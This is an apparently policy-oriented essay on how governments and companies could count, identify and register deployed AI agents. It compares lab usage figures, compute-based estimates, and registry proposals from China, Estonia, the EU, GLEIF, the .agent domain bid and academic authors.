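Some developers now publish figures on agent use by their own staff. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in mid-August 2026. Before June, its agents worked fewer total hours than its people. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day. Spread over 24 hours, that averages about one running agent for each researcher at work that day.

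*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agent hours outnumbered employees' hours by six to one by August. By the same arithmetic, that is an average of two agents per employee running around the clock. The two companies' figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's covers only its research organisation and Anthropic's covers only interactive agents.

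Both are ratios, so a total would also require the number of people at work. They also leave out customers' agents, which are probably far more numerous. OpenAI tracks how many of its researchers run four or more agents at once, including subagents, but it uses each person's daily peak. Adding those peaks would overstate the number of agents running at one moment, since people reach their peaks at different times. OpenAI also says its figures cover most but not all use of coding agents.

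A count of interactive agents may become less informative over time. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* concludes that neither human attention nor current infrastructure is sufficient for people to keep managing more and more agents interactively. If growth shifts to agents that work in the background, a figure like Anthropic's would miss much of it.

Outsiders should also be able to check the totals. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems to monitor figures such as how it allocates computing power. With similar access, they could check a count of agents against the company's logs. The public may see less of this information than regulators. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which follows 13 organisations,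 describes progress on public reporting as uneven and notes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure.

### Estimates from computing power and tokens

People without access to a company's records can start an estimate from its chips or its tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Epoch AI's estimate of about 7 million "digital workers" at OpenAI shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. Epoch AI first estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips for running models, enough to generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT's message numbers suggested about 20 trillion, and combining the two methods gave a median of about 19 trillion.

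Epoch AI then had to decide how many tokens equal a day of human work. At the speed of human thought, a person gets through about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so 19 trillion tokens would be the work of about 80 million people. But on a set of software tasks, GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI also mentions an older method, dividing a company's computing power by that of the human brain, which gives around 100,000 workers.

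To estimate the number of running instances instead, divide the tokens generated per second by the speed of a single instance. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second. Assuming each instance produces 50 tokens a second, 4.4 million instances are generating text at once. Assuming 200 tokens a second, the estimate falls to 1.1 million. Either estimate would include ordinary chats and leave out agents waiting for a website or a person, which produce no tokens while they wait but still have their permissions.

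Computing power is hard to misreport. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that it is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a tool that estimates how much computing power five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models). A separate figure for inference makes an estimate of the number of deployed agents less crude.

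Even an accurate total may not show a change in which models are running. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell 59.2 per cent. The computing power used by other models rose 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop, so the total hardly changed. These were training runs, but a deployer could switch its agents from one model to another with just as little effect on the total.

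These estimates are best for catching large errors. A deployer that reports 8,000 running agents but uses enough computing power for 100,000 should explain the difference.

### When a total is enough

A total is enough for decisions about a whole population of agents, if it is broken down by model and permission. A deployer could use it to decide how much money to set aside in case every copy of a model fails at once. A regulator could use it to see whether hospitals depend too heavily on one model. Neither needs to identify individual agents, and an error of 10 per cent would rarely change the decision.

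Anyone who has to act on particular agents needs individual records. To stop a faulty agent, a deployer needs its identifier and those of its descendants, and a payment company that wants to reverse fraudulent purchases needs to know which agents made them. Merging lists and working out shared budgets also require individual records, though the regulator only needs to see the results.

Deployers could keep the individual records and report the totals, while an auditor checks a random sample of entries against the cloud company's logs. Suppose a deployer lists 10,000 agents as running, and the auditor finds that 40 of 400 sampled entries belong to agents that have already stopped. The auditor can estimate that 9,000 of the listed agents are running, give or take 300, after checking 4 per cent of the records. But the sample comes from the deployer's list, so it can't reveal agents that the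 deployer left out.

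## Choosing who keeps the registry

An auditor who samples a deployer's list can't find the agents that the deployer left off it, so it matters who keeps the list. The keeper could be a company that builds or runs agents, a cloud company that rents out hardware, a service that agents use, an independent body or the state, but none of them can see every agent.

The table shows what each organisation can see of four example agents. Restocka's purchasing agent runs on rented servers and uses a commercial model. Maria now runs her own agent on her laptop, and it sends its questions to a commercial model over the internet. A student runs an agent on a rented server with an open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download. A retired engineer runs the same model on a computer at home.

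| Agent | Developer | Deployer | Cloud company | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restocka's | Requests to its model | Almost everything the agent does | Servers that Restocka rents | Orders and payments |
| Maria's | Requests to its model | There isn't one | Only the developer's servers | Visits and payments |
| The student's | Nothing | There isn't one | A server that the student rents | Visits and payments |
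| The engineer's | Nothing | There isn't one | Nothing | Visits and payments |

Services are the only group that might notice all four agents, but they learn little about any of them. An independent body or a government office has no column because it sees agents at work only when they visit its own website, and otherwise depends on what others report.

### Developers and deployers

A deployer such as Restocka has the best records. It knows when each instance starts and stops, which helper belongs to which parent, and which customer is paying. The developer knows the model version and the number of tokens, but it may not be able to tell whether fifty requests came from one agent or fifty.

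Restocka gains by reporting too few instances if it pays a fee for each one, and by reporting too many if investors read the number as a sign of growth. It also has a reason to collect more than the registry needs, because a record of everything dental clinics buy would be worth money to glove makers.

A breach at Restocka would expose only its own customers. Bankruptcy could do more damage to tracing, because the records might disappear with the company before Northgate could find out who had ordered the gloves.

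Some deployers don't have a complete list to hand over. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, described a version of this problem at a defence intelligence conference in August 2026. He said the US government had no single system for establishing an agent's identity across its agencies. Older security practice gave users and devices as little access as possible, but agencies now give an agent everything it needs to work alone. Cossa wants to use a common identity system as the basis for deciding what each agent may do, and planned to start testing tools that autumn.

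PYMNTS compares such an identity to a birth certificate. The government deploys agents itself and needs these identities to list them. Until it has its own list, it would be in a weak position to demand lists from companies. The identities would show how many agents had started, but to count the agents still running, agencies would also need a record of when each one stopped.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), guidance from an international meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026, makes traceable identity one of ten principles for managing agents. Bengio and colleagues write that responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and that no single actor can make agents reliable and secure. That is a good reason not to rely on deployers' lists alone. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that they count among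 the fastest-growing projects of its kind in history. People can download it and run it themselves, without any company keeping a list of the copies.

### Cloud companies

A cloud company knows who pays for a server and how heavily it is used. It could report the student's server, which no deployer would report. It can also check a deployer's claims about computing power against its own billing records. But it usually can't tell how many agents a server is running, and few customers would let it read their servers' memory to find out.

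Banks must already check who their customers are, and some governments have considered a similar rule for cloud companies. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including those who buy through resellers. The companies would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

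The Department was thinking about training, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Agents need much less hardware, so a know-your-customer rule would help find them only if it covered small accounts such as the student's. Even then, it would produce a list of customers rather than agents. If 1,000 customers each rent one server, the list has 1,000 names whether they are running 1,000 agents or 2 million.

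A cloud company that checks customers strictly loses business if its rivals ask fewer questions, so it has a motive to do the minimum. The largest cloud companies also have a motive to collect more than the registry needs, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell their own agents and could use a detailed record of what customers run to see which competitors were growing. A breach would reveal the same information to outsiders. If a cloud company shut down suddenly, many of the agents on its servers would stop too, so the main loss would be the past records that investigators need.

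### Banks, phone companies and websites

Among the services that agents use, a bank is the strongest candidate to keep the registry. It has already checked who owns the account, and it could see the engineer's agent as soon as that agent paid for something. However, it can't see whether a parent agent started the engineer's agent.

Other services know less. A phone company can identify the customer who rents a number, but thirty agents can make calls from that number at once. A website may not be able to tell an agent from a person. The website can check a credential if an agent presents one, but it still sees only that agent's visits to its own pages.

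A registry kept by banks would record only agents that spend money, so an agent that writes fake reviews or breaks into computers might never appear. Its total would also include some agents more than once unless the banks merged their lists.

Services also have mixed motives. A bank may prefer not to publicise how many fraudulent agents it let through, and a shop would like to know every customer's budget. If one service failed, only a small part of the information about agents would be lost. A breach at a bank could do much more harm, because its records link people's names to what their agents bought.

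### An independent body

The domain name system is the usual model for an independent registry. ICANN, an international non-profit organisation, assigns each ending, such as .org, to a registry that keeps the only list of names with that ending. Drake's proposed registry would divide the work similarly.

The Agent Community Foundation wants to use this system for agents directly. It hopes to run a new domain ending, .agent, and to set rules on transparency and liability for anyone who registers a name. Esther Dyson makes the case for the bid in *A critical and timely question*. She was ICANN's founding chair and now advises the bid, so she has an interest in its success, though she says it is not a financial one.

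Dyson argues that companies whose profits depend on agents shouldn't certify them. A threat of punishment doesn't deter an agent as it does a person, so the registry should link each agent to people or organisations that can bear the consequences. She would also require whoever registers an agent to carry liability insurance, because an insurer with its own money at risk would check more carefully than a marketing firm. Insurance might also help with counting agents, because an insurer has to know roughly how many are in a fleet to set a price for covering it.

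ICANN has opened applications for new domain endings for the first time since 2012. Community groups had until 12 August to apply for priority, which lets them avoid an auction against richer bidders. Dyson hopes for a decision in 2027. She thinks the AI tools company Vercel and the cryptocurrency firm Unstoppable Domains may bid if there is an auction. The foundation's founder, Balazs Nemethi, warns that a winner from industry would control how people find agents, which trust signals they see and what registration costs.

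The bid's independence is open to question. Its supporters include Hugging Face, Replit, Oracle and Alibaba Cloud, all of which sell or host AI products, and Alibaba also develops the Qwen models. Dyson says the foundation wants to represent those who build and use agents, not the developers of the underlying models. That will be hard to sustain if the builders are also its main backers. A name like .edu, which only educational institutions can use, does not raise this conflict of interest.

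Domain names also show how an independent registry can become lax. ICANN leaves most rules to the registries. Anyone who pays can have a .org name, although .org was originally meant for non-profit organisations. Anguilla, which owns the .ai ending, earns money from companies that have no connection to the island. A registry funded by fees has little reason to turn applicants away. A registry can also be sold to a new owner. Dyson took part in a successful campaign to stop the sale of the .org registry to a private-equity firm.

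Even a strict .agent registry would cover only some agents. Dyson expects it to serve agents sold to individuals and small businesses, while larger customers rely on their own contracts and security. A breach might reveal little if most of its records were public, but someone who took control of the registry could redirect people from a trusted agent to an impostor.

The legal entity identifier, a 20-character code for organisations that take part in financial markets, is a closer precedent for adding up totals across related entries. Governments promoted it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to work out how much the many companies in the Lehman Brothers group owed and to whom. GLEIF, a non-profit foundation, oversees the bodies that issue the codes and check each applicant against official sources such as company registers.

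GLEIF has also developed a verifiable version, in which the code comes inside a signed credential. An organisation can use the credential to show that a particular person is authorised to act for it. In September 2026 GLEIF published a paper on using this system for payments by agents. The aim is to establish who sent an agent, what it can do and for how long (McConvey, 2026, *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*).

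GLEIF can confirm that Northgate Dental exists, but it can't tell how many agents the clinic uses. A private person such as Maria can't get a code. The codes would be most useful in other people's records. If Restocka and every other deployer listed Northgate under the same code, a regulator could add up all the permissions the clinic had given to agents from different companies. The list of organisations is already public, so a thief would gain little from copying it. A stolen signing key would be more dangerous, because the thief could impersonate companies.

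### The state and China's identity codes

A government has an advantage over any private keeper because it can check applicants against its own records of people and companies. It can also keep a registry running when no company would find it profitable. A government is more likely to want to collect too much information than to report too little, though one that has promised to control agents may also prefer figures that make it look successful. If their own government's registry fails, people can't move to another state's.

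China has begun issuing identity codes under GB/Z 185-2026, a series of national guidance documents on how agents from different companies should work together. PlusStd's catalogue entry, *GB/Z 185.2-2026* (2026), dates the part on identity codes to 22 May 2026. The market regulator announced the series in late June. 卢 (2026) lists a unified system of authentication and tracing and lower development costs among the series' benefits in the Xinhua report *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*.

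China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, in *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), explains the seven parts. They cover:

1. the overall architecture
2. the format, allocation and management of identity codes
3. registration, accounts, credentials and authentication
4. descriptions of what an agent can do
5. ways for agents to find each other
6. ways for them to interact, in pairs or in groups
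7. their use of outside tools

Once an agent has passed a check, an organisation called a registration service provider opens an account for it, allocates an identity code and issues credentials. Two agents must authenticate each other before they work together, and their credentials help determine what each may do. The scheme allows a registration to be updated, suspended, reactivated or revoked later.

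These functions would help an investigator. A suspended code also gives other agents a reason to refuse to deal with its holder. But suspension depends on whether an agent has permission, not whether it is running, so a count of valid codes would include agents that nobody had switched on for months.

The ministry says that each code belongs to a single agent, but doesn't say whether an agent is a software product or one running copy of it. A product seems much more likely, because an agent has to pass verification, receive an account and then publish a description of its abilities. That procedure would make little sense for a helper that lasts six minutes. If a code does refer to a product, all copies of it could share one entry.

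The ministry doesn't mention any duty to register either. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (马) calls the series guiding technical documents, as the "Z" in GB/Z indicates, so companies may ignore it unless another rule requires them to follow it. (马 counts eight documents but lists the same seven subjects.) Three government bodies, including the internet regulator, had called on 8 May for stronger efforts to implement such standards. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the state broadcaster described the goal as a unified identity framework for all agents, but the guidance alone can't achieve that.

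*给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (王 and 夏, 2026) reports that agents in key industries received the first codes, just over 2,000 of them, at a ceremony in Beijing in July. A deployer that starts 2 million instances a day starts 2,000 in about a minute and a half. The organisers have published an English translation and plan Russian and Arabic versions, so agents from other countries may eventually carry codes in the same format.

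The ministry doesn't explain how the codes fit with the system that He and colleagues describe, in which two state agencies each hold half of the link between an agent and a verified person. Whether the two are linked affects how much damage a breach could do. A list of products and their abilities is mostly information that companies want to advertise, but a list that also named the owners of personal agents would need much better protection. A product could also receive two codes if two providers registered it without comparing records.

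A registry is easier to keep when each agent has one body, as China's plans for robots show. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) reports that a development area in Beijing has launched a platform that gives every humanoid robot a 29-digit code, which it keeps from manufacture to retirement. Anyone can scan a robot to see its maker, model and production date. An official could compare the number of robots registered as still in service with the number of machines in a warehouse.

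### Estonia's agent code

Estonia's plan originally had a broader aim than its current bill. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) announced on 17 June that an advisory board had agreed to go ahead with "AI ID codes", with the support of Prime Minister Kristen Michal. The codes would let agents act for people, companies and other organisations within limits that others could check. For example, a user could let an agent view data but not change it, or make payments only up to a certain amount.

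The idea builds on the way Estonians already act for each other online. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) explains that an accountant files a company's taxes under the accountant's own identity, with rights that the company has granted. The tax office knows that the accountant isn't the owner, what the accountant may do and when that permission ends. But as Stan reports, the system lets only humans authenticate or sign. An agent filing the same return has to use its owner's login, so the tax office sees only the owner.

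Every resident of Estonia has an eleven-digit personal code, and a permission in the Estonian system links the giver's code to the recipient's. An agent has no code, so it can't be entered as the recipient. Ilves, giving a personal view and not government policy, described a design in which each person could request an additional code in the same format, probably beginning with 9. A separate register would hold these codes and link each to its owner.

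Ilves says the additional code represents the person's machine identity, which one or many agents can use, so it wouldn't identify any particular agent. He cites Taavi Kotka's point that somebody might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on any given day and needs only one separate identity for all of them. This lets the user replace an agent without registering again, but it makes the register useless for counting agents.

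By October the government had a bill, and the economy minister, Liina Vahtras, wanted it passed quickly. Vahtras had previously run e-Residency, Estonia's programme of digital identities for foreigners. The Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости reported on 19 October that other institutions had 12 days to respond (*Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности*, 2026). Practitioners, state bodies and lawyers had already criticised the bill, but the other ministries had not commented.

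According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), the original draft of Estonia's plan let both people and companies register agents, and each person could register several. Under the revised plan, only individuals can register agents at first, one each. The government would see how this worked before going further.

Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of objections. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared, said it could be dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it as written. Arne Ansper, a development manager there, argued that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. The agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, both as secure as an Estonian ID card. Giving broad powers to agents with weaker protection could make the whole system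 less secure.

Ansper's criticism is consistent with Ilves's account of why personal codes are safe. Estonians can print their codes on invoices because the code is only an address, and a thief would also need the owner's card and PINs. An agent code would be just as harmless by itself, but it would also prove nothing. A bank could look up code 9-something in the register and see that it belongs to Maria, but it would still need proof that her agent was the one using it.

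The State Chancellery was the only government body that had approved the draft by the deadline. Vahtras replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and wouldn't give agents identities of their own. That purpose is more modest than the June announcement suggested. It answers the fear that Estonia was about to recognise agents as legal persons, but not Ansper's point about security.

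Estonia's cabinet approved the bill on 12 November, but Parliament must still pass it. Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia’s Code for AI* that it would amend the Public Information Act. According to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (Деловые ведомости, 2026), the bill is meant to show whether a person or an agent took an action, and to make sure that agents' actions are safe, controllable and tied to a specific person. Supporters called the plan a bold step, while critics called it a publicity stunt.

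Central identity systems can fail, as Estonia's did in 2017, when researchers found a flaw in the chips of more than 700,000 ID cards. The government suspended the cards' certificates until their owners updated them. A similar flaw in agent codes could stop agents across the country at once. A breach of the register would show who used agents, but it would reveal far less than a deployer's activity logs.

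### The number each scheme would give

None of these schemes would give a regulator a count of running agents, because each would count something else and a single entry could stand for many agents.

| Scheme | What a regulator could count | What one entry could conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer checks by cloud companies | Customers, and perhaps the hardware they rent | Every agent on a customer's servers |
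| GLEIF's verifiable identifier | Organisations that have one and use it for agents | Every agent an organisation sends |
| The .agent ending | Names that owners have registered | A whole fleet of agents behind one name |
| China's identity codes | Registered agents, probably as products | Every running copy of a product |
| Estonia's agent code | People with a registered agent | All the agents a person runs |

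Estonia's total is the easiest to interpret. The country has about 1.3 million residents, so at one code each, the register could never contain many more entries than that. If 50,000 people sign up and run an average of 20 agents each, the register will show 50,000 entries, although a million agents are running. It will also omit every agent that a company runs for itself, and companies probably run most of the agents that matter to a regulator.

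Estonia could still use its total to learn how quickly people were adopting agents, and China could use its total to learn which industries were registering them. A regulator who wanted to know how many people a new rule would affect might prefer Estonia's total to a count of running agents. But neither country's total would have shown that 10,000 purchasing agents were about to buy the same worthless product.

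### Dividing the work

In the most promising arrangement, deployers keep the detailed records, and a public body receives totals and may inspect the records. Bank supervision works in roughly the same way, with each bank keeping its customers' accounts and a supervisor who receives regular totals and can inspect the books.

For agents, it might work as follows:

1. Each deployer keeps a full entry for every instance that it starts. If Restocka's agent hires a translation company's agent, the translation company records that one, so nobody counts it twice.
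2. The deployer regularly reports how many instances were running at each hour, grouped by model and by what they could do. Because every deployer uses the same hours, a public body can add the figures together.
3. The deployer also sends a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's records. This short string reveals nothing about their contents, but it would no longer match if somebody changed the records later.
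4. The public body compares the totals with figures from cloud and payment companies. It inspects a random sample of deployers, along with any whose numbers look wrong.
5. A court that needs the name behind a particular agent asks the deployer for it.

The public body would then hold little that a thief could use against individuals. But dividing the records doesn't necessarily reduce the number that leak. Suppose every organisation has a 2 per cent chance each year of a breach that exposes all its records. A single central registry would have a 2 per cent chance of exposing everything. If 50 deployers each held an equal share, and breaches were independent, at least one deployer would probably have a breach in any given year.

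1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

Each of those breaches would expose only a fiftieth of the records, so the average loss under both arrangements is 2 per cent of the records a year. Dividing the records means that no single breach exposes everyone, but it could raise the average loss if small deployers have weaker security than a central registry would.

Speed is a stronger argument for a central list. Suppose 40 deployers use a model with a dangerous fault. A central keeper could look up every affected agent and revoke their credentials within minutes. Under the divided arrangement, the public body would have to contact 40 companies. If ten of them had 500 agents each and took a day to respond, 5,000 faulty agents would keep running for that day. The public body could reduce the delay by keeping a list of which deployers use which models, with a contact at each who can be reached at night.

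Totals also hide overlapping permissions. If Northgate lets agents from three deployers spend from the same 500-dollar account, each deployer will report 500 dollars, and the public body will count 1,500. Including a code for each principal in the reports, such as GLEIF's, would solve this for organisations, but it would also begin to recreate the central list that the arrangement was meant to avoid.

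Inspection could lead to the same result, because a public body that may look at any record at any time could copy them all. To prevent this, the law could require inspectors to give a reason, look only at samples and leave the records where they are. But a body with too few inspectors might take years to notice that a deployer had left agents out of its records, since the fingerprints show only whether the records were altered afterwards, not whether they were complete that day.

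The most serious objection is that many agents have no deployer. Maria, the student and the engineer would send no reports and keep no records for the public body to inspect. The body could offer them a voluntary code like Estonia's, which would at least show how many people had come forward. But if more users moved their agents from companies' servers to their own computers, the deployers' totals would fall while the number of agents stayed the same or grew. A regulator who looked only at those totals might think people were using fewer agents.

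## Making people register their agents

Companies are free to ignore China's guidance on identity codes, and Estonians don't have to request agent codes. A voluntary registry mainly attracts those who gain from being identified, such as a deployer that wants its customers' trust. To get a fuller list, governments can require registration and punish those who don't comply, or offer registered owners something valuable, such as protection from lawsuits. Businesses that provide services agents need, such as banks and phone companies, can also restrict unregistered agents.

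The law could require developers, deployers or users to register agents. Developers are few and easy to inspect, but the developer of an open-weight model doesn't know that the student with a rented server is using it. Deployers such as Restocka could register far more instances, because their own software starts them. A duty on users would in principle cover Maria, the student and the retired engineer, but officials would have to enforce it against millions of people, many of whom don't know when their agent has started a helper.

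Requiring registration for access to a service affects anyone whose agent needs that service, including foreigners and people who run agents at home, but it doesn't affect agents that never use the service. Offering a benefit for registering attracts only those who want the benefit, probably companies with a lot to lose and not fraudsters.

### A duty written into law

The EU's AI Act includes a duty to register, though it applies to products rather than running instances. Companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, for uses such as hiring or credit scoring, must enter them in a European Commission database before putting them on the market. The compliance guide *EU Model Register* lists the main contents of an entry: the provider, the system's name and purpose, the area of high-risk use, the countries where it is on sale, and data from the check that the system meets the Act's requirements.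 Most entries will be public. Public authorities that use such a system must also register their use.

Suppose a company sells a hiring agent to 400 private employers, and each runs 50 copies during a busy week. The database will contain one entry for all 20,000 instances. The entry will show whether the product is still on the market, but not whether any copy is running. Restocka's purchasing agent probably won't appear, because buying gloves for a dental clinic isn't a high-risk use.

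Registration was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed it. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the obligations for high-risk uses will now apply from 2 December 2027. Digital Policy Alert says the amendment also changes the registration requirement itself. The database may eventually help an official find every company that sells hiring agents in France, but it will not record how many agents those companies' customers run.

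In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield calls for a registration scheme specifically for AI, which the United States did not have at the time. She argues that governments need registration before they can apply most other rules. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames on its population from the fourth century BCE, and states elsewhere later used surnames and land registers to collect taxes. Modern governments register cars, pesticides, medical devices and companies. Courts depend on these records too. Someone who sues a company doesn't have to track down its shareholders, because the company must name a person and an address to receive legal papers. An agent that makes contracts for several days without supervision has no such address, so its customers may not know whom to sue.

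Hadfield would put part of the duty on buyers. In 2023 she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry for the most advanced models. Commercial customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as employers do for hiring someone who has no permission to work. For agents, anyone who does business with one would have to check that it was registered. Foreign agents would then have to register to find customers, and officials wouldn't have to look for every offender themselves.

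Revoking a registration would also work as an off-switch. Suppose a regulator revokes a faulty purchasing agent's registration at 10:00. Its next order fails if suppliers check the registry before every order, but it can keep buying until the following morning if they check once a day. Hadfield suggests that a customer's software might have to check the registry each time it uses a model.

Frequent checks would help the registry keeper count running agents, a side effect that Hadfield doesn't discuss. Each time a supplier asked about an agent, the keeper would learn that the agent was active. The count would miss agents that were reading websites or waiting for approval, since nobody would be checking them. The keeper would also learn which suppliers each agent dealt with, unless the system hid which supplier was asking.

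Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu say in their proposal that an ID system could start without new legislation, as companies adopt existing technical standards. In her own paper, Hadfield explains why private schemes may not be enough. They can set rules between their members, but someone harmed by an agent they never dealt with has no agreement to rely on. The two positions are compatible if companies build the system first and a law later extends it to everyone.

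### Slowing down unidentified agents

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues propose that services slow down agents without identifiers but still admit them. A service can set the limit where few people would notice it. For example, a phone company might let any customer make 20 calls an hour without an identifier and require one for any more. Somebody phoning relatives would be unaffected, but a scammer who wanted to make 2,000 calls would have to identify the agent. The phone company wouldn't need to decide whether each caller was a person or a machine, which it may be unable to do.

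But if the limit applies to each account, the scammer can open 100 accounts and make all 2,000 calls. The phone company could make accounts harder to get, perhaps by asking for a payment card. It could instead give all unidentified callers a shared allowance of, say, 5,000 calls an hour. The scammer's agents could then use up the allowance and leave honest callers waiting, but the total would never exceed 5,000 an hour.

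Chan and colleagues would ask for identifiers first for large payments and for services that contact people. A large payment can do a lot of damage in one step, and an agent that can reach people may persuade them to do things it can't do itself. Identifiers would be less useful for web searches, which have little direct effect on anyone. Hadfield and colleagues would similarly demand more from agents that open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials.

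Requiring identifiers only for large payments would help with tracing but could miss the strongest case for counting agents, in which many agents each spend a small amount. The 10,000 purchasing agents described earlier may each spend up to 500 dollars. If a bank demands an identifier only for payments above 1,000 dollars, none of them will need one, although together they can spend 5 million dollars. Banks already look for customers who split a large payment into small ones, but these agents act for thousands of separate customers. A payment company could instead ask every agent buying from a seller for an identifier once that seller's income rises sharply.

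An agent can also benefit from another agent's identifier without copying its key. An agent with a valid identifier could buy goods and hand them to an agent without one, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a teenager. Chan and colleagues doubt that services could easily track or prevent this.

The spread of HTTPS is an encouraging precedent for an access condition. HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, which needs a certificate to use it. Chan and colleagues note that HTTPS became the norm without central enforcement, because browser makers, search engines and other organisations pushed for it. Browsers began to warn people about sites that didn't use it, and Let's Encrypt offered free certificates. Firefox users loaded around 40 per cent of pages over HTTPS at the end of 2015, and more than 80 per cent five years later.

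Agent registration may not spread the way HTTPS did. A few companies make the browsers that almost everyone uses, so a browser warning about a website without HTTPS could drive away many of its visitors. No company has that much influence over all the services that agents use, although the big payment networks may come close. Visitors also learn little about who owns a website from its HTTPS certificate, while an agent registry would ask for the principal's name. And even if every website had adopted HTTPS, counting certificates wouldn't have given the number of web servers, because many servers can share a certificate.

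Shops also have a reason to let unidentified agents in. Hadfield and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the consulting firm BCG in which 42 per cent of consumers said they would let AI do all their shopping for at least one type of product. A shop that turned away unidentified agents would lose some of those customers to a less demanding rival. Governments could remove the rival's advantage by imposing the same rule on every shop or bank. Chan and colleagues suggest that a government might require certain important services, such as financial institutions, to obtain identifiers from agents.

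Very strict rules could push agents towards services that don't check who is using them. Hadfield and colleagues are especially worried about cryptocurrencies, which people and agents can use without proving who they are. They suggest that developers train their agents to refuse cryptocurrency payments unless a human has explicitly asked for one. That might work for a developer's own products, but users of open-weight models could retrain them to stop refusing.

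### Protection in return for registration

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, relies mainly on benefits. Kevin Werbach proposes a registry that runs on a blockchain and has three tiers, with more protection for those who provide more:

| Tier | What registration involves | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | The agent receives a unique identifier | The legal system can see that the agent exists |
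| Standard | The owner supplies a defined set of information | The agent gains a recognised legal status, and registration brings legal protections |
| Full | The owner posts a surety bond and accepts a procedure for disputes | Money and a way to settle claims are available if something goes wrong |

A surety bond is a third party's promise to pay, up to a fixed sum, if the owner doesn't. Werbach would set it up through a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that can release money automatically when agreed conditions are met. The dispute procedure would be in a Ricardian contract, a document that both people and software can read.

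The main incentive to register is limited liability. A company's shareholders can normally lose only what they invested, and Werbach would offer comparable protection to people who register their agents, though a court could remove it if an owner abused it. He also expects the records to help insurers price coverage for agents. Insured agents would be more attractive to do business with, so more owners would register, which would give insurers better records. Werbach thinks this cycle could continue without government mandates.

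*Law at the Speed of AI* gives a reason to think deployers would want such protection. If courts held them strictly liable for everything their agents did, and they could not manage or insure that risk, many might not use agents at all.

But limited liability can also leave victims with unpaid losses. If an agent with a $10,000 bond causes $100,000 of harm, the victim may have to bear the remaining $90,000. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case, the defendant owned shares in ten taxi companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance the law required. A man injured by one of the cabs argued that the whole fleet should pay, but the court rejected his claim as he had pleaded it. An owner of risky agents could divide them among registrations in the same way.

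The number of entries in the registry would therefore depend more on the price of the bond than on how many agents were running. If protection were cheap, owners might register one fleet as hundreds of separate agents to limit what a victim could claim from each. If each bond cost 50 dollars a year, nobody would buy one for a helper that runs for six minutes. Owners would register a product or a whole fleet once and let every instance share the entry. Offering a benefit for registration could still produce a reliable list of agents that have money behind them.

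### A company run by AI

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib go further with their human-owned, AI-run company, which they call an "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation. It can hold property, make contracts and appear in court in its own name. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel and colleagues describe a public registry that would support it:

1. The humans who form the company disclose that they own it, and the registry records any later change of owner.
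2. The company receives a secure digital key, which its owner gives to an AI manager.
3. The manager gives other agents limited permissions. One may read emails, for example, while another may make purchases of up to 100 dollars.
4. The registry lists these permissions and the public keys that go with them. When an agent tries to buy something, the seller's software checks its signature and its authority, and the purchase fails if the agent has exceeded its limit.
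5. A person who suffers harm sues the company. A court can take the company's assets, and investigators can find its owners.

The check in the fourth step would take milliseconds. A bank lending to an ordinary company today may need phone calls, notarised documents and meetings to confirm that the person asking for the loan is authorised to do so.

The registry wouldn't record how many agent instances work for a company, just as most company registers don't record how many employees a company has. Thousands of instances could act under a single company's permissions. The registry's list of permissions might reveal some of them, but a manager could let many instances share one permission.

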